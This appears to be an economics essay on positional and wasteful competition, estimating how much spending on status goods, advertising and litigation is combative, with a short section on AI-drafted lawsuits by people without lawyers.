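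Migration rules out only some values of δ. If someone earns $2,000 a year where the average is also $2,000, a δ of 0.45 gives them a satisfaction of 2,000 − 0.45 × 2,000, or 1,100. Moving to a job that pays $25,000 in a country where the average is $50,000 raises it to 2,500, so a person who cares a good deal about rank would still go. If the job paid $20,000, satisfaction would fall to −2,500 and they would stay. People do migrate for jobs that pay well under half the local average, so either δ is lower than 0.45 or migrants keep comparing themselves with people at home. The second explanation is plausible for someone who sends money back to a village, and a linear formula is a crude way to model a tenfold change in income anyway. Still, migration is substantial evidence against the idea that only relative income matters.

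Taxing status goods might also just move the competition elsewhere. People care about rank in many things besides cars, and often more strongly. In Mageli's survey, 55 percent chose rank for scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, more than for any of the goods. In Germany, a child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose rank than the higher absolute level. Parents who spend less on cars may well spend more on tutors, and Korean families already compete this way. The shift could still be an improvement, because children learn something from tutors, but it would recover only part of what Frank hopes to save. Health and safety were among the least positional items in Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, according to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, so shifting spending to them would be the clearest gain.

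### From a preference to a share of spending

An average δ of 0.40 to 0.45 for income does not necessarily mean that 40 to 45 percent of household spending is positional. A result from Alpizar and colleagues might seem to support that reading. They prove that the δ for income is the average of the δs for individual goods, weighted by how people divide an extra dollar among them. The survey averages roughly fit this result if about a quarter of an extra dollar goes to things as positional as cars and housing, and the rest to things like insurance and vacation.

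However, the weights refer to an extra dollar. The first dollars a family spends on housing buy shelter, which is useful whatever the neighbours have, so the positional share of the whole budget is probably lower than the share of the last dollar. A high δ also doesn't necessarily mean heavy spending on status. δ can be high because the good has little other use, in which case people may buy less of it. Alpizar and colleagues give heavy trucks as a possible example. Most people who buy one need it for work, so the buyers who spend most may be those who care least about how their truck compares with other people's.

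A more useful figure is how much spending would disappear if everyone held back together. Alpizar and colleagues calculated the taxes that would make people hold back, assuming vacation is untaxed. If everyone spends a dollar on cars, each person gets only 50 cents' worth of satisfaction, compared with 64 cents for vacation. Cars should therefore cost 64/50 as much as they do now, which means a tax of 28 percent. The corresponding tax is 31 percent on housing and almost zero on insurance. Excluding students who gave uniformly extreme answers and using the ratio formula raises the taxes to 55 percent on cars and 67 percent on housing.

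Alpizar and colleagues report only the taxes, but these can be roughly converted to spending. If households keep paying the same total for cars and housing after the tax, a 28 percent tax cuts what they buy by 22 percent, and a 67 percent tax cuts it by 40 percent. For a household that spends 30 percent of its budget on housing and 10 percent on cars, the reduction is 9 to 16 percent of the whole budget.

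This range depends on the answers of 325 students at one university, and on the assumption that everything else people buy is about as positional as insurance and vacation. It could be too high, because the German and American surveys found less concern for rank, and because some of what looks like rivalry between neighbours may be people learning from each other. It could also be too low, because the questionnaire shows respondents everyone's insurance as clearly as everyone's car, while in life people see their neighbours' cars more easily. Insurance and vacation are therefore probably less positional in life than in the survey, which would widen the gap the calculation relies on.

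Neither Mageli nor Behringer and colleagues convert their answers into a share of spending. Kim and colleagues estimated how much spending the status motive drives, but only for education in South Korea. For household spending as a whole, the evidence suggests that joint restraint would remove about 10 to 15 percent, with 40 to 45 percent as an upper estimate of the share that buys relative standing. The lower range is the better guide to waste, since a household that cares about rank in everything it buys can't reduce waste by spending its money on something else.

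## Advertising: informing buyers or taking them from rivals

Advertising is the easiest part of firms' competition for customers to measure, because the companies that sell it report their revenue. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) projects global advertising revenue of $1.3 trillion for 2026, excluding US political advertising. That would be 8.9 percent more than in 2025 and the highest share of world output since 1999.

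In December, WPP Media raised its growth figure for the global ad market to 11 percent, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026). Its updated forecast puts social media revenue at $453.9 billion, or 34.5 percent of all advertising revenue, according to Sostav.ru's *WPP Media прогнозирует рост мирового рекламного рынка на 8,5% в 2027 году* (2026). That puts the total at about $1.32 trillion, slightly more than 1 percent of the $126.3 trillion in world output that the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects for the same year.

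Other forecasters get different totals. The research firm WARC expects $1.34 trillion, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). The agency group Dentsu expects 6.5 percent growth to $1.16 trillion in 2027, which implies about $1.09 trillion in 2026. Sostav.ru warns that the WPP Media and Dentsu figures are not fully comparable, since WPP Media counts what media companies receive and Dentsu counts what advertisers spend. Advertising is therefore between 0.9 and 1.1 percent of world output, depending on the forecast.

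The share is higher in the United States, where it has averaged 2.2 percent of output since 1980, close to the 2.4 percent spent on research and development. *Style over substance* (Cavenaile, Celik and colleagues, 2024) reports both figures and notes that the 2.2 percent leaves out what firms spend on their own sales staff. An estimate that includes such spending puts American marketing at 7 to 8 percent of output.

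### Constructive and combative advertising

The English economist Alfred Marshall divided advertising into two kinds in *Industry and Trade* (1919). Constructive advertising draws attention to chances to buy or sell that people may want to take. Combative advertising repeats a name until people choose it over a rival's. A plumber who puts up a sign in a town with no other plumbers is advertising constructively, while two cola makers who each rent a tenth billboard on the same road are advertising combatively.

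Economists since Marshall have developed three accounts of how advertising works. In the first, advertising persuades people by changing what they want, so they stay with a familiar brand even when it costs more, and new firms struggle to win them over. In the second, it informs buyers about what exists, where to get it and at what price, which makes sellers compete harder. In the third, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993), advertising is a complement to the product, something people consume along with it. A perfume, for example, is worth more to its wearer because the advertisements made it glamorous. Some of that extra worth is positional, since an advertised watch impresses only people who have also seen the advertisements.

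The first two accounts make opposite predictions about prices. Economists could test them on eyeglasses because in the 1960s some American states restricted advertising by opticians and others did not. In *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972), Lee Benham found that people paid about a quarter more in the states with restrictions, so in this market, at least, advertising mainly informed buyers.

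An advertisement can inform buyers and still take customers from a rival, as when an optician advertises a lower price and draws customers from the shop next door. So we can't tell from an advertisement's content alone how much of its effect is positional. We also need to know where the new customers came from.

### How rivals' advertising cancels out

Cavenaile and colleagues have a formula that shows how advertising by one firm can undo another's. Let *a* be a firm's advertising, on a scale where zero means none. The quality that buyers see in its product is

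(1 + a) / (Λ + (1 − Λ) × the industry average of 1 + a)

where Λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. When Λ is 1, the bottom line equals 1, and one firm's advertising does nothing to how buyers see the others. When Λ is 0, buyers judge each firm only against the industry average.

If Λ is 0 and neither of two toothpaste makers advertises, both have a perceived quality of 1. If one then advertises at a level of 0.5, its numerator rises to 1.5 and the industry average to 1.25. Its perceived quality rises to 1.2, and its rival's falls to 0.8 although the rival's toothpaste hasn't changed. If the rival also advertises at 0.5, the average rises to 1.5 and both firms' perceived quality returns to 1, so both have paid to advertise and buyers see the brands as they did at the start.

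With Λ at 1, the same two campaigns would have left both brands at 1.5. Λ therefore determines how much advertising by a whole industry raises the quality buyers perceive. Cavenaile and colleagues estimated it from the accounts and market shares of listed American firms between 1976 and 2004, where a firm's share rises with its own advertising and falls with its competitors'. Their estimate was 0.0199, which means advertising is almost fully combative. At that value, the two toothpaste campaigns together raise perceived quality by about 0.7 percent, compared with 50 percent when Λ is 1.

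The estimate of Λ does not establish that 98 percent of American advertising is combative. The formula's denominator is the same for every firm in an industry, so it cancels out when we compare one firm with another. Market shares can show that customers moved between firms, but they are a poor guide to whether the industry gained customers, because they add up to 100 percent whatever happens to total sales. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the rest of the model. Cases where something changed the advertising and someone recorded what happened to sales provide better evidence.

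### Cigarettes after 1971

A federal ban took cigarette advertisements off American television and radio at the start of January 1971. The ban is a good test of Tollison's claim that rival firms would agree to drop wasteful advertising if antitrust law allowed it. In 1969 the cigarette makers had offered to stop advertising on the air if Congress protected them from antitrust suits. Congress passed the ban instead, which gave them the same result without an agreement.

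If broadcast cigarette advertising had only moved smokers between brands, banning it should have left total sales unchanged and raised profits. Smoking per adult had been falling for several years, and it rose slightly after the ban. This doesn't prove that the advertising had no effect on how much people smoked, because the ban also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to carry alongside the ads.

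E. Woodrow Eckard, in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991), found that cigarette makers' profit margins rose in the years after the ban. The firms may simply have saved money they had been spending to cancel out each other's advertising, in which case the ban ended a waste. Or the loss of television may have made it harder for new brands to challenge established ones, which could then charge more. Eckard leaned towards the second explanation, under which part of the extra profit came from smokers paying higher prices and was not a saving to society. Studies of tobacco share prices around the ban, which might have shown what investors expected, give mixed results.

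The saving did not last. Shi Qi's *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2013) found that the industry's advertising spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. Cigarette makers could still advertise in magazines, in newspapers and on billboards. The lottery model predicts something like this, because total spending in the model doesn't depend on the cost of effort. Banning the most effective medium makes each customer more expensive to reach, but the prize is as large as before, so companies end up spending about as much on less effective media.

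### What the advertiser gains and what rivals lose

Statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol, give a cleaner measurement. American drug firms advertise them to patients on television, but because firms choose where to advertise, comparing places that see more or fewer advertisements can mislead. In *Ask Your Doctor?* (2019), Michael Sinkinson and Amanda Starc avoided this problem by using election campaigns. Candidates buy airtime in some cities and not in others, for reasons unrelated to cholesterol, and their advertisements displace those for drugs. Sinkinson and Starc also used a regulatory intervention that affected only one of the drugs.

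When a firm ran 10 percent more advertisements, its revenue rose by 0.76 percent. When its rivals ran 10 percent more, its revenue fell by 0.55 percent. If both do it, each gains about 0.21 percent. For two firms with equal sales, 72 percent of the advertiser's gain (0.55/0.76) comes from its rival and is therefore positional.

The rival's loss equals 72 percent of the advertiser's gain only if the two brands are the same size. If the advertiser sells twice as much as its rival, the share falls to 36 percent, because the advertiser gains 0.76 percent of a larger revenue and the rival loses 0.55 percent of a smaller one. Unadvertised statins also gained 0.2 percent for each 10 percent rise in advertising for the whole category. Suppose those drugs together sell as much as one of the two equal brands. One brand's extra advertising then raises category advertising by 5 percent and the unadvertised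 drugs' revenue by 0.1 percent, which lowers the net loss to others from 72 to about 59 percent of the advertiser's gain.

Most of the movement came from people starting treatment, not from patients changing pills. This is still business stealing, because the rival lost new patients it would otherwise have got.

Advertising on searches for a company's own name is close to the combative extreme. Someone who searches for a hotel chain by name has usually decided on that chain, but a competitor can pay to appear above it. *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* (Simonov, Nosko and Rao, 2018) reports experiments with thousands of brands on Bing. When no competitor was advertising, a brand's advertisement on its own name raised its traffic by only 1 to 4 percent, because most people would have clicked the free link underneath. The effect was much larger when competitors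 were also advertising, so the main use of these advertisements is to stop competitors from taking customers.

In *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* (2021), Simonov and Shawndra Hill studied companies that advertise on searches for a rival's brand. The advertisements took traffic from the brand that people had searched for, but those visitors were worth less because many soon went back to the search results. So the hotel chain pays to keep people who were already looking for it, while its rival pays for visitors who often don't want the rival's hotel.

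These search advertisements are combative but cause little direct waste, because showing an extra line of text costs the search engine almost nothing. Most of what the two hotel chains pay is a transfer to Microsoft. A rival's glossy catalogue wastes more than its search advertisement, even if both take the same number of customers.

### Advertisements that hardly work

Many advertisements don't take customers from anyone. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman, in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), measured how television advertising affected sales of 288 American packaged-goods brands. They compared neighbouring counties on either side of a television market border, where people shop similarly but see different amounts of advertising. For the median brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by roughly 1 percent (an elasticity of 0.014). About two-thirds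 of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose a brand sells $100 million a year and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales after production costs. If spending 1 percent more on advertising raises sales by 0.014 percent, the brand sells $14,000 more and keeps $5,600 of it. The extra advertising is worth buying only if it costs less than $5,600, so the brand should spend no more than $560,000 a year on advertising. Shapiro and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of brands were losing money on their last dollar of advertising, and that the whole campaign paid for itself for only a third of brands.

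This is mostly evidence against a wasteful arms race. In an arms race like the shoe shops', a firm that stops advertising while its rivals continue loses customers. Shapiro and colleagues estimated what happens when one brand changes its advertising and its rivals don't, and the typical brand would have gained by cutting back. A pure contest would also produce far larger effects than they found. In the lottery model with two equal rivals, a firm that raises its spending by 1 percent raises its market share by half a percent, which is more than thirty times the elasticity they estimated.

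This waste comes mostly from ads that have little effect, rather than from competition with rivals. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and brings in $300,000 of margin. Society loses $700,000 if all of that margin comes from new demand, and $1 million if all of it comes from competitors. The first $700,000 is lost either way because the campaign sold so little. Weak effects therefore don't prove that advertising is a zero-sum contest, since an ad that nobody acts on takes no customers from rivals.

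It is unclear why firms keep paying for this advertising. Advertising managers may want larger budgets than shareholders would like, and simple comparisons of sales with advertising overstate its effect because firms advertise most when they expect to sell most. The finding also concerns familiar brands advertised on television. Shoppers already know the leading ketchup, but an advertisement for a new product could have a much larger effect.

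### What advertising gives back

Advertising also pays for free media such as broadcasts, search and social networks. Jeremy Greenwood, Yueyuan Ma and Mehmet Yorukoglu include this in their model of the American economy in *"You Will:" A Macroeconomic Analysis of Digital Advertising* (2024). In the model, consumers gain from the growth of digital advertising, but the market still provides less free media than would be best, because media companies earn what advertisers will pay rather than what audiences would.

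This changes how much of the spending counts as a cost. The shoe shops' extra money went into paper and printing, but when advertisers pay a television channel, part of the money funds programmes and part becomes profit, which is a transfer to shareholders. WPP Media estimates that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon receive 57.6 percent of advertising revenue outside China, so a large part of the $1.32 trillion goes to companies that also provide free services.

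Advertisements might also harm viewers by irritating them. Facebook has kept a random group of users free of advertisements for years, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024). They offered 53,166 users money to give up Facebook for a while and compared the amounts that people with and without advertisements would accept. The median was about $32 a month, and the two groups didn't differ significantly, even though the study was large enough to detect a gap of a little over $3 a month. Either the advertisements bother people very little, or they help people find things they want enough to make up for the bother.

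The result doesn't show whether the advertisers' rivals lost anything. The $32 a month is what Facebook is worth to one person while everyone else stays on it, not the value of having Facebook exist at all.

Better matching of buyers to products is potentially a much larger gain. Cavenaile and colleagues (2024) assume in their model that all advertising is combative, yet shutting it down completely makes people as much worse off as losing 0.86 percent of their consumption. Firms with lower costs advertise more, and they also charge high markups and so produce too little. Advertising draws customers to these firms, so more of what people buy is made at low cost. Without advertising, output falls by 4.6 percent at once. The loss later shrinks because firms that can't advertise put more into research, which raises annual growth from 2 percent to about 2.07 percent.

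Taking customers from a rival can therefore create value if the customers end up with a better producer, but less advertising would achieve this nearly as well. In the same model, the best policy is a 62.9 percent tax on advertising, which raises welfare by 0.52 percent, and a 25 percent tax achieves more than half of that gain. Efficient firms still advertise more than the others under a tax, so customers still move towards them, but all firms spend less on advertising. Total advertising is too high even though abolishing it would make things worse, as is usual when the last dollar spent is more positional than the average one.

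The 0.86 percent figure is small and depends on the model's assumptions. When firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, shutting down advertising makes people slightly better off. When advertising only improves the advertiser's image and doesn't harm its rivals', a shutdown makes them 5.38 percent worse off. In every version of the model, some tax on advertising is better than none.

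A newer model, which shares three of the four authors, starts from the opposite assumption. *A Theory of Dynamic Product Awareness and Targeted Advertising* (Cavenaile, Celik and colleagues, 2026) treats advertising as information. In the model, people know only a few of the products on sale, and advertising introduces them to others. A firm can reach more people, or it can aim at those most likely to want its product, as when a maker of left-handed guitars advertises to left-handed guitarists. Reaching more people pushes prices down because buyers have more sellers to choose from. Better targeting reaches keen buyers before they hear of an alternative, so the seller can charge them more.

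They fitted the model to the United States in 2005 and 2014, as digital advertising took off. In the model, American consumption in 2014 would have been 10.6 percent lower if advertising had stayed as expensive as in 2005. The model also includes business stealing, which pushes firms to advertise too much. But firms also ignore the benefit buyers get from finding a product they prefer, which pushes them to advertise too little, and this second effect is consistently larger.

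The 10.6 percent is hard to accept at face value. It is worth roughly three times what American firms spend on advertising, and it falls to 3.7 percent without the growth in the number of product categories. The model also estimates how well targeting works by comparing click rates on targeted and untargeted advertisements. As the Bing experiments show, people often click on an advertisement for something they were about to find anyway, so clicks probably overstate what targeting adds.

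The two models disagree mostly because they assume different things. One assumes that advertising only moves buyers between rivals, which implies that firms do too much of it, while the other assumes that advertising only informs buyers, which implies that firms do too little. Neither model can be used to determine the actual mix of the two effects.

### How much of it is combative

Among these studies, only the one on statins measures the advertiser's gain and the rivals' loss in the same units. It gives a positional share of 72 percent for brands of equal size and 36 percent for a brand twice the size of its rival, before counting the small gain to other drugs. The share is probably above 72 percent for advertising for cigarettes and on searches for a company's own name, since the buyers already know what they want. It is below 36 percent for the plumber's first sign and advertisements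 for new products.

A defensible range for the combative share of all advertising is therefore about 35 to 75 percent. If spending divides the same way as the gains, this is between $460 billion and $990 billion in 2026, or 0.4 to 0.8 percent of world output. The range is wide, and both ends come from one class of drugs in one country. More studies like the one on statins, for cars, insurance or phones, could narrow it considerably.

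The range describes whose customers the advertising wins, not how many resources it wastes. Less is wasted where the money pays for free media or ends up as profit, and more where advertisements reach people who ignore them. Even so, 35 percent is well above the zero that Lockwood and colleagues assign to sales work.

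## Litigation: legal spending that each side must match

An advertisement may bring in people who would otherwise have bought nothing, but legal work cannot increase the sum in dispute. Suppose a customer sues a builder for $100,000 over a leaking roof, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of what the two spend on lawyers. In the lottery model, each spends $25,000 and has an even chance. If the builder then spends $25,000 more, the customer's chance falls from a half to a third, even though the customer's lawyer does the same work as before. The customer's expected award falls by about $17,000, and the builder's expected payment falls by the same amount.

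Most disputes settle because both sides can foresee what a trial would cost them. After legal fees, the customer can expect to gain $25,000 from a trial and the builder to lose $75,000, so any settlement between those amounts is better for both. The earlier they settle, the more they save in legal fees.

### Stakes, costs and discovery

Legal spending in this model rises in proportion to the sum in dispute, so the two sides would spend a total of $100,000 on a $200,000 claim. The stakes can also be unequal. If the builder has fitted the same roof to other houses, losing might bring more lawsuits, so the case might be worth $300,000 to the builder but only $100,000 to the customer. The builder would then spend $56,250 and the customer $18,750, and the builder would win three times out of four even though the evidence is the same.

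Spending also depends on who pays the lawyers. In the United States each side normally pays its own, whoever wins. In England the loser usually repays much of what the winner spent as well. Let S be the sum in dispute, x a party's own spending, y its opponent's, and φ (phi) the fraction of the winner's costs that the loser must repay. A party gets back φx if it wins and pays an extra φy if it loses. Weighted by the chances of winning and losing, these come to φ(x − y), so the party's expected gain is

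S · x/(x + y) − (1 − φ)x − φy

Under the American rule φ is zero, and an extra dollar of legal work costs a dollar. When φ is one half, that dollar costs 50 cents on average. Each side spends S/(4(1 − φ)), which in the roof case rises from $25,000 to $50,000, so together they spend $100,000, the full amount at stake. If the loser had to repay everything, extra spending would cost nothing on average and neither side would have a reason to stop. English courts limit this by refusing to award costs they consider unreasonable.

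The same rule discourages people from suing. With φ at one half, the customer's expected gain from a trial is zero, compared with $25,000 under the American rule. Florida made losers pay in medical malpractice cases between 1980 and 1985. Edward Snyder and James Hughes, in *The English Rule for Allocating Legal Costs* (1990), found that patients dropped more claims and that defendants spent more on the claims that went ahead, as the model predicts.

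In discovery, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and the side making the demand doesn't bear the cost of answering it. Suppose a request costs the customer $1,000 to write and the builder $10,000 to answer. If it adds $3,000 to the customer's expected winnings, the customer will send it, and the two sides will spend $11,000 to shift an expected $3,000 from the builder to the customer. The builder would also pay up to $10,000 to avoid answering, so even a weak claim can be worth something in a settlement. But discovery may also turn up an inspection report showing that the builder knew about the leak, which makes the verdict more likely to be right.

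### Hiring a lawyer because the other side has one

*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, by the economists Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, measures what a lawyer achieves when the other side has one and when it doesn't. The two shoe shops were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each did better by spending more but both ended up poorer.

Their main data come from 814 pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their public-sector unions, mostly police, from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. Let *a* be how far a lawyer shifts the expected award and *x* the lawyer's fee, both as a share of the wage bill. If the employer has no lawyer, the union gains *a* − *x* by hiring one. If the employer has one, the union loses *x* by hiring one and *a* by not hiring one. When *a* is larger than *x*, both sides hire lawyers, the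 expected award is the same as if neither had, and each side is worse off by *x*.

Ashenfelter and colleagues compared their results with three earlier studies of other disputes:

| Outcome measured | Neither has a lawyer | Only this side | Only the opponent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer wins a New Jersey pay dispute | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Union wins a case over a dismissed worker | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
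| Share of claim awarded to plaintiff, Pittsburgh | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Mother gets custody, two California counties | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

In the first three rows, a lawyer helps a lot when the other side has none, but when both sides have one, the result is statistically no different from when neither does. In the Pittsburgh figures, a plaintiff whose lawyer takes a third of the award keeps 55 percent of the claim against a defendant without a lawyer, slightly less than the 60 percent the plaintiff would get if neither side hired one. But a defendant can cut the award from 60 to 24 percent of the claim by hiring a lawyer, and the plaintiff then has to hire one too. The plaintiff ends up with 43 percent after the fee, and the defendant pays 65 percent plus the cost of a lawyer.

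The gaps might partly reflect which cases attract lawyers. A lawyer may turn down a weak case, and a father who hires one probably wants custody more than a father who doesn't. This bias is smaller in pay disputes, because a lawyer can strengthen the case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. Several studies that randomly offered people lawyers also found that lawyers help, though one found only a modest improvement.

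In New Jersey, hiring a lawyer was clearly worthwhile for each side. Lawyers shifted the expected pay rise by more than 2 percentage points, and a permanent 1 percent rise for one officer was worth $2,000 to $3,000. Fees were about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer. In a town with 50 officers and final offers 1.5 points apart, the two sides would have been fighting over $150,000 to $225,000 and spending up to $20,000, or 9 to 13 percent of the amount at stake. This is far below the half that the lottery model predicts, perhaps because these hearings offer few ways to spend more.

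Both sides used lawyers in 30 percent of cases in 1978 and in 67 percent from 1990 to 1995. Lawyers may have done some good in the first six years, when employers who had one made offers about half a percentage point higher, which narrowed the gap between the two sides. That effect then disappeared, but the fees continued. Some unions and employers avoid these fees by agreeing to a fast form of arbitration that usually bars lawyers. Such an agreement is harder to reach for strangers who meet only once, like two drivers after a collision.

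### What the legal system costs

The largest published total covers torts, which are claims for injury or damage from causes such as car accidents and faulty products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tort Costs in America* (2026) puts costs and compensation in the American tort system at $655.6 billion in 2025, or 2.12 percent of output. The consulting firm Brattle Group produced the estimate for the Chamber. The Law Gazette describes the Chamber as the world's largest business lobby and a leading advocate for curbs on litigation funding and collective lawsuits. Businesses are often the defendants in tort cases, so the Chamber has an interest in a high estimate.

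The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *New Report* (2026) presents the total as a hidden cost of more than $4,900 per household, but an earlier edition found that 53 cents of every dollar went to plaintiffs in 2020 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). If that share still holds, about $347 billion of the 2025 total was compensation, which is a transfer, and about $308 billion, or 1 percent of output, went to lawyers, insurers and administration. Tort costs have grown at nearly the same pace as the economy since 2020, when the Chamber put them at 2.1 percent of output, although the Chamber emphasises that they are growing faster.

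Even the 1 percent includes more than the cost of lawsuits. The estimate combines insurance data with an allowance for companies that insure themselves, and insurers settle many claims, such as those after minor car accidents, without anyone going to court. Legal services of every kind, including wills, house sales and mergers, make up somewhat more than 1 percent of American output in the national accounts, excluding the work of in-house lawyers. The two figures overlap, so adding them would count some spending twice.

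Patent suits have produced a similar argument over what counts as a cost. Some firms own patents but make no products, and earn money by suing companies that do or selling them licences. James Bessen and Michael Meurer estimated in *The Direct Costs from NPE Disputes* (2014) that these firms' claims cost companies $29 billion in 2011. The data came from a survey by RPX, which sells protection against such claims. David Schwartz and Jay Kesan objected in *Analyzing the Role of Non-Practicing Entities in the Patent System* (2014) that the surveyed companies were not a random sample, and that most of the money was settlements and licence fees, which are transfers.

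That makes $29 billion a poor measure of waste, but such transfers can still do damage. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Kominers found in *Patent Trolls* (2019) that these firms target companies with plenty of cash, even when the cash has nothing to do with the patent in dispute. Companies that settled with them or lost in court did less research afterwards. A payment to an inventor who really was copied encourages research by rewarding it.

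### What lawsuits produce besides transfers

People outside a case can benefit from it. The threat of paying damages makes companies more careful, and a ruling on an unclear law can settle thousands of disputes that never reach a court. A supplier can ship goods to a stranger before being paid because a court would enforce the contract. An economy without courts would probably be much poorer, but the last dollar spent on a lawsuit may still add little. In New Jersey, the expected award was about the same when both sides had lawyers as when neither did, so the lawyers did little to change the incentives of towns and unions.

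In *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (1992), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out when people buy too much legal advice before they act. If a factory must pay for all the harm it causes, advice that lowers its own costs lowers society's costs by the same amount, so the factory buys the right amount.

Under a negligence rule, the factory pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose that without legal advice it spends $40,000 on safety, falls just short of the standard, and pays for an expected $60,000 of harm. If a lawyer tells it what the standard is, it spends $50,000 on safety, expected harm falls to $45,000, and the factory owes nothing. The advice cuts the factory's costs from $100,000 to $50,000, but it cuts the total cost to everyone only to $95,000. The factory would pay up to $50,000 for advice that is worth $5,000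 to society. The other $45,000 is harm that its neighbours now bear.

Legal advice bought after an accident comes too late to prevent it, and Kaplow and Shavell argued in *Legal Advice about Information to Present in Litigation* (1989) that the prospect of such advice doesn't necessarily make people more careful either. Lawyers strengthen the incentive to take care if they help careful defendants more than careless ones, but weaken it if they reduce everyone's damages by the same fraction. In the second case, courts could cancel the effect by raising damages, leaving the legal fees as the only lasting result.

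None of this shows what share of litigation as a whole is positional. The best-known attempt to measure lawyers' net effect compares countries' economic growth with their numbers of law students, and it can't separate the effect of lawsuits from that of drafting contracts.

### AI tools and people without lawyers

For two decades, about 11 percent of federal civil cases in the United States, excluding prisoners' cases, involved a party without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number in which both sides had lawyers stayed roughly constant. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise among plaintiffs, whose share without lawyers was almost flat before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and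 has since grown by about 3 percentage points a year.

Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations, more household debt and federal agencies no longer bringing cases on people's behalf. More debt is a poor explanation, because people who fall behind on debts mostly get sued, and nearly all of the increase came from people doing the suing. The loss of agency cases may explain part of the jump in 2025, but the share had already risen to 14.5 percent in 2024. The pattern across types of case is also consistent with AI. The increase came mostly in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases.

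Measurements of AI use in the documents themselves are less reliable, though the upward trend is convincing. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI text in 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Researchers at Stanford found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined in Santa Clara County, California. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* also reports that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

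The new plaintiffs win no more often than earlier ones did. Among closed cases in the categories that Cohen-Sasson studied, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6 percent of the others, even though the AI-style complaints cited more law. But the number of federal cases involving someone without a lawyer that settled within six months rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Some of those settlements must involve claims that people could not previously have afforded to bring, and others may be payments to end weak claims. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has value even for people who lose.

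It is harder to establish whether opponents now spend more. By the second quarter of 2025, cases involving someone without a lawyer generated 23.3 docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in their first six months, up 38 percent from the period before AI. That count includes filings by both sides and the court's own entries. Cases with lawyers on both sides went from 18.2 to 22.5 entries, up 23 percent. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race, but the lawyers in cases with lawyers on both sides were not responding to the new plaintiffs. Cheaper drafting would produce the same increase even if neither side were reacting to the other.

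Defence lawyers report higher costs. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that one employers' law firm counted 49 percent more employment suits by people without lawyers in 2025. Such firms earn fees from these suits, so their accounts are weak evidence, but a company has to answer every complaint, however poor. It may also have to check whether the cases cited exist. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up, most of them in cases of people representing themselves. Not every company matches the other side's effort. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits* recommend assessing each claim early to keep costs down.

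Cheap drafting can also lead people to reopen disputes that had ended. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a woman who, according to the insurer Nippon Life, settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed ruled out reopening it. Nippon Life alleges that she then used ChatGPT to try anyway, and it is suing OpenAI.

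## Finance: what the sector costs and what it delivers

Finance is far larger than litigation, and much of what it does is not zero-sum. Greenwood, Ialenti and Scharfstein report in *The Evolution of Financial Services in the United States* (2025) that the American sector grew from 4.8 percent of output in 1980 to 7.6 percent in 2006 and has stayed at about 7 percent since the financial crisis. At that share, its wages and profits came to about $2.2 trillion in 2025.

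If ten nurses have $5,000 each in savings and a baker needs $50,000 for an oven, a bank can pool the savings, check the baker's accounts, chase late payments and let each nurse withdraw money at any time. Without the bank, the baker might never get the oven. The financial sector also handles payments, spreads risk through insurance and diversified funds, and produces prices that help other people make decisions. For example, a company's directors can look at its share price to judge whether investors expect a new factory to pay off.

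The positional part of finance is mostly in trading, where a buyer who times a purchase well profits at the expense of whoever sold too early. National accounts add traders' pay to loan officers' pay, so the sector's size can't be used to tell how much of it is positional.

### Two cents on the dollar

The economist Thomas Philippon compares what the sector earns with the amount of finance it provides. The formula in Philippon's *On Fintech and Financial Inclusion* (2019) is

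unit cost = finance industry's wages and profits / (household debt + companies' debt and shares + deposits and similar liquid assets)

The total counts only what households and non-financial companies owe or own. Including the banks' own books would inflate it, because a mortgage that passed through three banks would appear three times.

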